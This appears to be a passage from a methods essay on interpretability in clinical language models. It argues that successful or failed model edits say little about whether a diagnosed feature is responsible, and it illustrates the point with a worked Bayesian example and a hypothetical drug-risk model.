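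Researchers had already questioned this kind of inference in general language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location and found, in their example, that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the behavior is located where the edit was made.

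Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit when a note describes the patient as Black, and this effect runs entirely through feature a. A researcher who wrongly suspects feature b could train b to subtract 0.5 on the same notes. The racial gap would disappear even though b played no part in causing it. Asking the model to ignore race also reduced racial gaps in most of Ahsan and Wallace's tasks, and this didn't require knowing which features carried them.

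A failed remedy doesn't refute the diagnosis either, for the same reasons that a null result from a perturbation doesn't show that a feature is unused. Basu and colleagues' failure to correct triage errors is an example. When the remedy involves training, the model may also learn another way to make the same association.

How much a researcher should learn from either result depends on how often the remedy would work if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose she is 50% confident in a diagnosis, and the remedy would work 50% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 40% if it is wrong. A success should raise her confidence only to 56%, and a failure should lower it to 45%. She would learn more by testing the diagnosis directly. If she suspects that a model relies on line breaks, she can add line breaks to a note without changing the words and see whether the predicted risk changes.

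Even a correct diagnosis of the model doesn't settle whether to remove the association. Suppressing the drug feature in the invented model and retraining the model would give all 2,000 patients the same predicted risk, 15%. The model would no longer link the drug with death, but it couldn't identify the patients who most need attention. Finding out whether the drug helps them would still require comparing equally ill patients or running a trial.
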